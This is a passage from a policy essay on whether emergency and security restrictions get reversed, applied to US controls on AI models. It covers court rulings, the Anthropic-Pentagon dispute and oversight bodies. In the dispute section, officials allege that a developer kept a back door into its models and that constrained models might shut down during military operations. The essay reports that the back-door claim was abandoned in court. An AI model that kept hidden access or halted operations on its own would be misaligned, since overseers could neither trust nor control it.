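During the Second World War, the US Office of Censorship opened international mail and asked newspapers to follow a voluntary code on military news. It employed more than 10,000 people and had almost everything an agency needs to become permanent under Higgs's theory. President Truman ended press censorship as soon as Japan surrendered in August 1945, and the office closed within months.

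Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918, a First World War law that made it a crime to abuse the government in print, within three years. It kept the Espionage Act of 1917, which prosecutors still use against people who leak secrets. Nuclear secrecy also outlasted the Second World War. Very few people knew what it kept from them, whereas readers, editors and letter-writers noticed wartime censorship every day.

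Early in the pandemic, Higgs predicted in Reason that COVID-19 would enlarge government as past crises had. But stay-at-home orders, school closures and mask rules ended almost everywhere in the United States within about two years. The main exception was a health order that let border officials expel migrants without the usual asylum process. It lasted until May 2023, long after the rules that burdened American citizens had ended. Federal spending also stayed above its 2019 share of the economy, as Higgs would have expected, though rising interest costs and an ageing population contributed.

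### Evidence from other countries

American cases can illustrate a mechanism, but they cannot show how often it operates. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. This increase is relative, so if the risk in an ordinary year were 4%, it would be 7% under an emergency, and most democracies would still not erode.

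The emergency powers may not have caused the difference. A civil war can damage democracy directly and also lead a government to declare an emergency. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts also has a reason to declare one. Statistical controls address only part of this problem. The study also measures the decline of democracy in general, not whether a particular power ended on time.

In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied natural disasters, whose timing governments don't choose. They compared how much extra power constitutions give the executive in an emergency with how many people died in disasters of similar severity. More people died where the executive gained more power, even though emergency powers are meant to protect people. The relationship was stronger where governments could easily declare an emergency.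 Bjørnskov and Voigt think the likeliest explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to strengthen themselves. They infer this from death counts, however, and countries that give the executive more emergency power may also be worse at disaster relief for other reasons.

Both studies cast doubt on the idea that governments use emergency powers only as much as the danger requires. Neither shows that expanded powers always stay expanded, and the design of the power appears to matter.

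### What goes with reversal

Four conditions recur in the cases where a power shrank: the danger visibly ended, the power burdened a large group of people, the public could see what the power did, or legislators had to vote to keep it.

| Power | Visible end to danger | Many people burdened | Publicly known | Forced vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime censorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ended within months |
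| COVID-19 emergency | Largely | Yes | Yes | No | Ended after three years |
| Section 215 telephone records | No | Yes | From 2013 | Yes | Bulk collection banned in 2015; law lapsed in 2020 |
| Section 702 | No | Mostly foreigners | In part | Yes | Lapsed in 2026; collection continues |
| Post-9/11 emergency | No | Few Americans directly | Yes | No | Renewed every year |
| Patent secrecy orders | Unknown | Few | No | No | Total growing |

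Six selected cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest how the conditions work together. While the telephone programme was secret, Congress extended it twice when a deadline forced a vote. Two years after the leak, the same kind of deadline led to a ban. The post-9/11 emergency has continued even though anyone can read about it in the Federal Register, because the president can renew it alone and few voters feel its effects. Wartime censorship ended without a vote, since everyone knew the war was over and nearly everyone wanted their mail unopened.

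AI controls do poorly on the first condition. No event like a surrender or a vaccine will mark the end of the danger from AI models, and a later model may be more dangerous than the one that prompted the rule. But a narrower claim can have a visible end, such as the repair of the flaw in Fable's safeguards that prompted the June letter to Anthropic.

These measures differ widely in how many people they burden. The letter cut off every user of two popular models. The secret framework for testing new models directly affects a handful of companies, and the Pentagon's list of foreign universities affects researchers with partners there. The public has seen the list and the text of the letter but not the framework.

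No current American control on AI models needs a vote in Congress to continue. Neither the 2018 export law nor Executive Order 14409 has an expiry date. Some AI measures rest on declared emergencies, which the president renews himself. One is a 2023 order on American investment in sensitive Chinese technologies. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also drew on an emergency about foreign hackers that President Obama declared in 2015.

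The June letter met two of the conditions, since its burden was broad and it became public through the press, and it ended in 18 days. The framework meets none of them. If AI controls follow the pattern of the older powers, the framework is much more likely than another sudden shutdown of a widely used model to outlast its justification.

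## What can courts review, and what do they leave to the executive?

When someone sues over a control on AI, American judges are usually willing to decide whether a statute grants the power officials claim, whether an order silences speech, and whether officials followed the required procedure. They are much less willing to decide whether the danger officials cite is real.

### Orders that stop publication

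Judges are most sceptical of prior restraints. In June 1971 the New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of American decisions on Vietnam. After three instalments, the Nixon administration got a court order stopping the series. Fifteen days later, in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the Supreme Court lifted the restraint by six votes to three because the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying it.

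The justices wrote nine separate opinions, and later courts cite Justice Potter Stewart's standard. He asked whether publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Justice Byron White joined him, though White was confident that publication would substantially damage the public interest. White added that the government could still prosecute the newspapers afterwards.

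The harm must therefore be large, imminent and nearly certain. A claim of catastrophic risk from AI would probably fail, because it usually concerns an enormous harm that is uncertain and may be years away. Mark and Scher, who want to restrict dangerous AI, call these narrow requirements the largest legal obstacle to classifying AI research.

Justice John Harlan, dissenting, wanted much more deference. He would have let judges confirm only that the subject belonged to foreign affairs and that the responsible cabinet secretary had personally judged disclosure harmful, without testing that judgment themselves. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication.

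The government did win a prior restraint eight years later. *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The Energy Department said the article contained Restricted Data, a category of nuclear information that is secret from the moment it is created.

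In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren blocked the article's publication. He accepted that it was not a recipe for a bomb, but thought it might help a country build one sooner. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical, and because the Atomic Energy Act, unlike any law in that case, expressly allowed injunctions. He also weighed the harm of wrongly curtailing the magazine's freedom against the risk that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear annihilation.

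Supporters of strict AI controls make this same expected-loss argument, and it persuaded a judge who was applying Stewart's standard. Because the potential loss was so large, the judge almost dropped the requirement that harm be nearly certain.

No higher court decided whether he was right. In September 1979, days after the appeal judges heard arguments, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article, which had been blocked for six months under the "born secret" rule. No appeals court has ever ruled on whether the government may forbid private citizens to publish what they worked out for themselves.

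People who agree to prepublication review have much less protection. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer hand over the profits from a book he had published without submitting it for review, even though the government did not claim the book contained secrets. An AI researcher who signs such an agreement to get a government job or see classified test results may give up rights that an outsider would keep.

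### What a licensing system must include

Most AI controls don't forbid a particular article. They require permission first, and the leading case on permission concerns a cinema. Maryland made exhibitors submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one in Baltimore without doing so, and the state convicted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction and set out three safeguards for any such system:

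- The censor must decide within a short, fixed period.
- The censor must go to court to stop the film, and must prove there that the law does not protect it.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The reasoning applies well beyond films. A censor's job is to find things to censor, so the censor has little reason to value speech. An exhibitor may drop a film rather than pay for a lawsuit. The safeguards put the burden of delay and litigation on the government.

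The June letter to Anthropic had none of these safeguards. It had no end date, it left the company to seek a licence, and it did not require Commerce to go to court. Executive Order 14409 sets a 30-day limit on government access but includes neither of the other safeguards. The administration would answer that a voluntary scheme needs no safeguards, but courts can treat supposedly voluntary requests as censorship. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court did so with a state commission's "advice" to book distributors, because the distributors reasonably took it as a threat. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it was coerced, because it says it consented to delaying GPT-5.6.

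The safeguards also apply only where officials judge what someone says. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require them for park permits, which the city granted without regard to an event's content. Commerce could argue that a licence for an AI model likewise concerns what the software does, not what it expresses. The success of that argument depends on whether the restricted item is speech.

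### Source code in the courts

The 1990s fight over encryption exports produced most of the law on this question. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and discuss it at conferences. Officials told him he needed an arms export licence.

A federal trial judge held in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one. It found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The rules also failed Freedman's test because an application could remain pending indefinitely once officials referred it to the president, and an applicant could not ask a judge to review a refusal.

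The panel stressed that its holding was narrow and did not cover all software. It said it had no opinion on object code, the version meant for machines, because Snuffle did not involve any. Mark and Scher nevertheless read the holding as denying protection to object code.

Four months later, the full appeals court voted to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so no one could cite it as precedent. The government then relaxed its rules, and the case ended in 2003 without another ruling on appeal. The trial judge's opinions still stand, but they do not bind other judges.

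The ruling that still has force came in a case brought by Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The ruling binds federal trial judges in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. But the court also said that judges must consider what the code does, and that national security may outweigh the right to publish it. Because the export rules had changed, the court sent the case back without striking them down.

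EFF, the digital rights group that backed Bernstein's suit, now cites these cases against export controls on AI models, and writes that it helped establish that "code is speech". The phrase fairly summarizes what several judges believed, but it is weaker as a statement of law because the court withdrew the opinion that struck down the licensing system.

### Why weights are harder to classify than papers

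A paper is speech because someone writes it for others to understand. Source code is speech for a similar reason. A model's weights, however, are billions of numbers set by an automated training process. No one can read them as an explanation, and almost everyone who downloads them wants to run them.

There are still reasonable arguments for protecting model weights as speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated the sale of pharmacy records as speech, although the records were raw data that no one had composed as a message. Researchers also publish weights so that others can check their results, and some study weights directly to learn how models work. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software for copying DVDs, a federal appeals court held that even object code has some protection. But it upheld an order against posting the program because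 the order targeted what the program did.

*Corley* is probably the best guide to how a court would treat weights. A judge could assume that weights are speech, ask whether the restriction serves an important purpose without limiting much more speech than necessary, and uphold a well-drafted one. Mark and Scher doubt that weights are protected, but think courts would probably allow a licensing system for models even if they were. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also considers the question open and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. That seems sensible, since a system with the *Freedman* safeguards would survive review whether or not weights are protected.

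A user who is cut off from a running model wants to ask questions and read the answers, so her complaint differs from that of someone who wants to publish weights. The Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information since 1965, when it struck down a rule that made people ask the post office in writing for foreign communist mail. No court has decided whether that right covers a model's answers.

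### Two decisions that deferred

If a restriction affects speech, a court must still decide how much of the government's account of the danger to accept. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted nearly all of it. A group of Americans wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish organisation on the government's terrorist list, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. Federal law makes it a crime to give a listed group training or expert advice.

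The Court upheld the law by six votes to three, even though it applied a demanding standard of review. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges do not defer to the government on what the First Amendment means. But he gave weight to Congress's findings and a State Department official's statement that even peaceful help frees a group's resources for violence and makes the group look more legitimate. He reasoned that officials in this field must often rely on informed judgment because concrete evidence is hard to get. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that the government had shown no real link between lessons in petitioning the United Nations and terrorist attacks.

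The law allowed the Americans to speak publicly in favour of the PKK, as long as they did so independently. Under a similar AI rule, a researcher might be free to publish a paper but commit a crime by explaining it to a listed laboratory.

In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court ruled on 17 January 2025, a week after hearing arguments. It assumed that the law affected speech and applied an intermediate standard of review. The government had not shown that China had used TikTok's data against Americans, but the Court gave substantial deference to Congress's prediction that it might, given how much data the app collected about its 170 million users.

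The Court did not rely on secret evidence that the government had shown the judges but not TikTok, and Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion. The president then postponed enforcement of the law for about a year. The delay undercuts the claim that the matter was urgent, though it does not show that Congress misjudged the danger.

In both cases, the elected legislature had considered the specific danger and passed a law about it. But in the June letter to Anthropic, one cabinet secretary applied a general statute to a product that Congress had not discussed when it passed the law.

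### Two cases in which the claim was tested and failed

In January 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list of Chinese military companies, which would have barred Americans from buying its shares. The Pentagon's main evidence was that Xiaomi was investing in 5G and artificial intelligence, and that its founder had won an award from a Chinese ministry for building socialism.

Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked Xiaomi's listing in March. He observed that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and that more than 500 people had won the award, including the head of an infant formula company. The Pentagon had also misquoted the statute's definition. Contreras acknowledged that courts defer to the executive on national security, but he doubted that weighty security interests were at stake, partly because officials had barely used the power in the two decades since Congress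 granted it. In May, the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

The judge read the agency's explanation and asked whether the facts in it supported the conclusion, which required no secret expertise. But after such a loss, officials may only learn to write a better explanation. In 2025, another judge of the same court upheld the listing of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, under a newer statute, after the Pentagon had relisted the company with a fuller explanation.

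The first ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon took a similar approach. On 27 February 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on using its products for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended these measures.

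According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, Lin reasoned that the Pentagon could simply stop using Claude if it was worried about its chain of command, and that the measures looked designed to punish the company. Lin (2026) left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, so she was not deciding which AI the military should use. That made it easier for her to rule against the Pentagon.

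Anthropic's suit had some effect even before she ruled. The government's lawyers described a much narrower designation in court than Hegseth had announced publicly. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they said that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and that the designation did not stop a contractor from using a licensed copy to write software for national security systems.

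### One company, two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Hegseth relied on two statutes, and challenges under one of them go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the part of the designation made under that statute. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war.

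Lin made her ruling final on 27 August, and the Washington judges ruled the other way on 25 September. Parts of the two decisions are compatible because the statutes are worded differently. But the courts also gave opposite answers to questions that don't depend on that wording.

| Question | Lin, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic's technology a special risk? | No more than any other opaque AI model, as the government conceded | Enough of one, because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory update it |
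| Why did officials act? | To punish public criticism | Because contract talks failed |
| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes | No, because the matter was urgent and a hearing would have changed nothing |
| Result | Designation cancelled, government-wide ban blocked | Designation upheld |

Judge Lin had a fuller record in August than in March, and it weakened the government's case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the entire justification as a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was supposed to support. The memorandum relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into its models after delivery, a claim the government abandoned in court.

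Lin also thought the officials' conduct was inconsistent with their stated fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Immediately after the designation, a senior Pentagon official told Anthropic that a deal was very close.

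The Washington majority also had a serious argument. An army may reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier whose limits it rejects. A customer can't tell how a model will behave by inspecting its weights, and the developer decides how to train the next version. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that Hegseth had raised what the majority called the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

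That is a good reason to buy from someone else but a weaker one for a designation, because every AI developer trains its own models and could alter the next one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would now also be a supply chain risk. Judge Henderson, who dissented, also thought the law did not cover limits that a supplier enforces openly.

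The majority's reasoning about the missing hearing is the least convincing part of its decision. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority considered the lack of a hearing harmless because one "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. But officials were wrong about the back door, and Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports Lin's finding that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding. If a hearing is unnecessary whenever an official's mind is made up, the officials who most need correction are unlikely to get it.

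On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, considers one likely here because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request is known as of early December.

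Both rulings stand for now, so civilian agencies may use Claude, but contractors must keep it out of covered Pentagon work. The dispute has also affected people with no contract at stake. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people who work on AI said the government's actions chilled professional debate about the risks of frontier models.

### Limits written into statutes

Lin ruled for Anthropic on three grounds, each sufficient by itself, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). Officials had retaliated against speech, denied the company a hearing, and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets judges strike down agency decisions that exceed a statute or lack a reasoned basis. Xiaomi also won its case under that Act.

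The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's main requirements, including public notice and comment on new rules and ordinary judicial review. A judge therefore can't strike down an export control, such as a letter to a company, merely because Commerce ignored the evidence or explained its decision poorly. Congress had long given export controls a similar exemption because it considered them part of foreign policy and wanted officials to act quickly.

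A company can still argue only that Commerce violated the Constitution or that it acted wholly outside its legal powers. Judges make the second argument very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company in the Chinese region of Xinjiang argued that Commerce could not put it on an export blacklist over allegations of forced labour. The appeals court in Washington held that the company had to show an obvious violation of the statute, not just a mistaken reading, and that it probably couldn't.

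Anthropic might have come closer to a successful challenge in June. One provision that Commerce cited concerns emerging technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment, and Anthropic could have argued that finished AI models had never been through that process. Commerce would have pointed to its other legal ground, the rule on military intelligence users, and a court that found either ground plausible would probably have ended its review.

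If weights, or access to a model, turn out to be protected speech, the exemption that keeps judges out of ordinary export cases would be a constitutional defect. Freedman requires prompt judicial review, and the panel in Bernstein's case struck down the encryption rules partly because they lacked it.

In a declared emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president impose sanctions that restrict dealings with foreign countries and people. Amendments of 1988 and 1994 bar the president from using it to regulate trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and journals, in any format.

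Officials have read that exemption narrowly. In September 2003 the Treasury told the IEEE, the engineers' society that the NSA employee had warned in 1977, that it could publish papers by Iranian authors but needed a licence to edit them, because even correcting the grammar might add value to an Iranian product. The Treasury withdrew this advice for the IEEE's peer review and copy-editing in April 2004. Publishers and the Iranian Nobel laureate Shirin Ebadi sued over the remaining restrictions, and in December the Treasury issued a general licence for most editing and publishing. This solved the practical problem, but no court decided whether the Treasury's reading had been lawful.

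When President Trump tried to ban TikTok under the emergency law in 2020, two federal judges blocked him, partly because the exemption covered users' videos as informational materials. The 2025 ban survived because Congress had passed a separate statute to which the exemption did not apply. The exemption also doesn't restrict the Commerce Department under the 2018 export law, and the Treasury's sanctions rules for Iran don't extend it to software that is subject to export controls. An AI conference that accepts a paper from a sanctioned university is therefore much better protected than a developer who sends the same university a model.

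In February 2026 the Supreme Court set another limit on emergency powers when it held, six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency law's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. The Court could decide the case by interpreting the statute, without asking whether trade deficits or fentanyl smuggling were real emergencies, because the president could not gain a power that Congress had left out by describing a danger.

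The ruling gives AI developers limited help, because the emergency law plainly lets a president prohibit some transactions outright, and most AI export controls rest on the 2018 Act instead. The ruling does support a general argument against reading old statutes to cover very large new subjects. Mark and Scher expect courts to insist on a new act of Congress before any agency may license frontier models, under the "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear authority for decisions of great economic or political importance. But only three of the six justices in the tariff majority relied on that doctrine, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that it should not apply to foreign affairs.

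### Suing to read the rules

A rule that no one outside government has seen is difficult to challenge. On 1 September 2026 Protect Democracy sued to obtain the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models. Allen lists the defendants as the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. In August the group had asked for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it. The group also asked the court for a preliminary injunction, and submitted supporting statements from a state senator and others who say they need the information.

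The suit relies on the Freedom of Information Act, which allows judges very little deference to the government. The government must prove that each record it withholds qualifies for an exemption. The judge decides afresh whether it does and may read the records in private. Officials must release any part they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. In practice, though, judges usually accept a detailed sworn statement that disclosure would harm national security.

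Officials withheld in full all 30 records listed in the October index, which gives the group specific decisions to challenge. Agencies may withhold drafts and internal advice, but in general they may not keep secret the final rules they apply to the public. The administration could reply that a voluntary framework is not a rule, but it would then have to explain why companies treat it as one. The court can't decide in this suit whether the framework is lawful or wise, though the suit might make the text available to someone who can. No court is known to have ordered a release.

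### Why a company may prefer to negotiate

The recipient of an is-informed letter must obey it while a lawsuit proceeds or risk criminal penalties. It may also have to answer evidence that the judge can read but the recipient can't. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic waited 17 days for its first injunction, which Lin put on hold for another week. It waited 200 days for the Washington ruling, which went against it. It negotiated its way out of the June letter in 18 days.

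Even a court victory may not last. Commerce could replace a letter that a judge found defective with a better one, or officials could use a different power. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the government needed only one of its two designations to survive review. A developer will also need the same officials' cooperation for its next model.

So negotiating in June was probably sensible for Anthropic, but its agreement with Commerce left other companies without a ruling on whether a finished model is controlled technology, or whether answering a foreigner's question is an export. Similarly, when the government retreated over the hydrogen bomb article, encryption and the editing of Iranian papers, the people who wanted to publish could do so, but officials kept legal theories that no appeals ruling still in force had rejected.

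## Which reviews outside the courts have cut restrictions back?

Judges rarely ask whether the danger behind a restriction is real, but several bodies outside the ordinary courts do. Comparing these bodies by how often they narrow or end the restrictions they examine is simple but can mislead, because somebody chooses which cases each one sees. A panel that hears only the most doubtful secrecy decisions will overturn a larger share of them than one that reviews every decision.

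### An appeals panel for government secrets

Anyone may ask an American agency to review a particular classified document for release. The agency has a year to answer. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency, which then has 180 days to decide. After a second refusal, or if the agency misses either deadline, the requester can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), whose staff come from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). Under a notice from ISOO (2026), the staff must tell the agency about the appeal within 30 days, and the agency then has 60 days to send what the panel needs.

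The panel's members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the office of the director of national intelligence and the national security adviser's office, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The CIA may add a voting representative when a case involves its information. Members decide by majority, so the agency that classified a document can't keep it secret just by objecting. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) adds that the panel's rulings bind the whole government and that only the president can overturn them.

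The table shows the panel's decisions on documents. The figures come from an early ISOO summary, ISCAP's *Federal Panel Releases Communiqué For 2002* (2003), an ISCAP presentation (2019), and the 2024 annual report. The 2017 figures come from Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019).

| Period | Documents | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
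| First years, from May 1996 | 151 | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| 2002 | 101 | 11% | 55% | 34% |
| Fiscal 2017 | not given | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| Fiscal 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

In every period, the panel released something from more than half of the documents, but that doesn't mean that most American secrets are unjustified. According to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024), a small group of researchers dominates the appeals. These experienced researchers probably know which documents agencies tend to overprotect. Many of the documents are also very old. One appeal decided in 2024 concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961. The table also counts all partial releases the same way, whether they amount to one sentence or nearly the whole text.

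Even so, the panel includes defence and intelligence officials, who have little reason to be careless with secrets. When they reviewed what another agency had withheld, they often disagreed with the decision to withhold it.

The panel's main weakness is delay. In fiscal 2024 it decided 14 appeals, closed another 44 for procedural reasons and received 34 new ones. At that rate, the backlog of about 1,200 appeals, up from 221 in 2010, would shrink by 24 a year and take about 50 years to clear. The Laos appeal has a 2014 case number, and an appeal with a 2008 case number produced 38 Justice Department documents this August, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)*.

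More than half of the pending appeals exist because an agency missed a deadline. The August 2026 reform lets the panel send these cases back, but an agency that failed to answer within a year then gets another year. The reform's rule on precedent looks more useful because one ruling could settle many cases. Agencies must revise their classification guides to match the panel's rulings, and staff will check that they do. Until now the panel's example had done little to change how some agencies behave, as Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) complained.

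### Release by default after 25 years

Automatic declassification works on a much larger scale than the appeals panel, which reviewed 436 pages in fiscal 2024. Historically valuable records become public after 25 years unless they fall under an exemption that the panel has approved, and agencies need further approval to keep them secret past 50 or 75 years. Officials still review most of the pages first. infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016) reports that in fiscal 2015 agencies reviewed 87.2 million pages under this and two related programmes and declassified 36.8 million, or 42%.

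The release rate is lower than the panel's, but it is probably a better guide to how much old material no longer needs protection, because no appellant picked out these pages as doubtful. It is not much of a guide to newer secrets. A historian may be able to tolerate a 25-year wait, but by then a technical result will usually have lost most of its value to other researchers.

How much becomes public depends heavily on who has to act. Under this programme, an agency must find a reason to keep a secret, and tens of millions of pages a year have become public as a result. When a secret lasts until someone challenges it, a few persistent researchers bring most of the challenges.

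### The oversight board that lost its quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whole programmes instead of single documents. Its five seats are for members who can see secret evidence. The Board publishes reports but can't order an agency to stop anything. Its best-known success is its 2014 finding that the Section 215 telephone programme had achieved very little. That year it also judged the core of Section 702 surveillance lawful and valuable.

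The two reports made 22 recommendations. In 2016 the board concluded that officials had carried out each of them fully or in part, or had taken steps towards doing so. However, the board was assessing the results of its own work, and counting "steps" as success is a lenient standard. Congress, not the board, ended the bulk collection of telephone records.

In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the board's three Democratic members. Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* describes emails telling two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days or lose their posts. Only one member remained, and the board needs three for a quorum, according to the privacy group EPIC (2025). LeBlanc told Just Security that the loss also mattered in Europe, because an agreement on transferring Europeans' personal data to the United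 States relied substantially on the board's independent reports.

The two men sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ordered their reinstatement. Six weeks later the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order. The judges thought the president was likely to win, and answered the quorum argument by noting that the Supreme Court had allowed removals at other agencies despite similar arguments. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

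That ruling makes the case harder for the board, whose statute doesn't even mention protection from dismissal. At a hearing in November, the members' lawyer argued that Congress showed it meant to protect members from being fired when it moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted a clause from the statute, according to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). No decision is known. Even a victory might not revive the board, because Felten's term ended no later than January 2026, and reinstating LeBlanc beside the one remaining member would leave it one short of a quorum.

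The board's office still publishes work, including a staff report on Section 702 this April, just before a vote in Congress on renewing the law. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called the report a strong case for renewal. The post cited 98.5% FBI compliance with the newest search rules and a steep fall in searches about Americans since 2023, although the number of searches had risen again in 2025.

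Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the programme, told readers not to "fall for" the report. In *Wyden* (2026), he pointed out that the FBI's most sensitive searches, such as those about journalists and political organisations, had more than tripled and that the FBI would not explain why. He also objected that the report left out a secret interpretation of the law that the board had addressed in a classified annex in 2023. The report's findings may all be accurate, but by 2026 there was nobody left on the board to dissent. In 2014, members appointed by both parties had argued over the evidence and published their disagreements.

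### The surveillance court and its outside advocates

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges approve national security wiretaps in secret, has the worst reputation of these reviewers. From 1979 to 2012, the court refused 11 of the government's nearly 34,000 applications for surveillance orders.

The official approval figures make the court look more passive than it was. Government lawyers could withdraw or rewrite a weak application after hearing the concerns of the court's staff, and the figures then recorded an approval. In 2013 Judge Walton, then the court's presiding judge, told senators that 24.4% of applications over three months had changed substantially because of the court's questions. Later figures include changes as well as refusals. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications, refused 26, refused parts of 50 and modified 391. It altered or rejected 29% in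 total, though outsiders can't tell how many of the modifications mattered.

Counting applications also treats a wiretap on one person as equal to an entire programme. Collins (2026), in *ODNI Transparency Report Reveals Increased FISA Activity in 2025*, reports that the court issued three orders under Section 702 in 2025, including renewals and an approval of a new programme on drug trafficking. One mistaken approval of a programme with hundreds of thousands of targets could outweigh many corrections to individual wiretaps. The court arguably made such a mistake when it repeatedly approved the telephone programme.

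For most of the court's history, judges heard only from the government. Since 2015 they have had to appoint an outside lawyer with a security clearance when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless they decide it would be inappropriate. In 2018 Congress required the FBI to record its searches for Americans' communications. The FBI proposed to log all its searches without marking which ones concerned Americans. Outside advocates argued that this broke the law, Judge James Boasberg agreed, and a review court upheld him in 2019. The FBI then changed its procedures. Without that change, the searches that Congress argued about this year would be much harder to count.

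An advocate also persuaded the court to limit the use of Section 702 for vetting people who want to enter the country, out of concern that vetting could reveal the identities of Americans. In general, the NSA may now pass on information about an American only if it concerns terrorism or drug trafficking and probably has significant intelligence value. The Volokh Conspiracy post argues that this may be "overkill", since a border official could have good reason to know which American smuggler an applicant is working with.

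Two examples are too few to establish how often advocates succeed. Comparing cases with and without advocates would not settle it either, because judges appoint them in the hardest cases.

### Britain's one-person review

Britain gives a similar job to a single lawyer, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. The reviewer works part-time, has a security clearance, can question police and intelligence officers, and reports at least once a year to the government, which must put the reports before Parliament. Ministers can reject the recommendations. No reliable count of how many they have accepted is known, so the reviewer's record can only be judged from examples.

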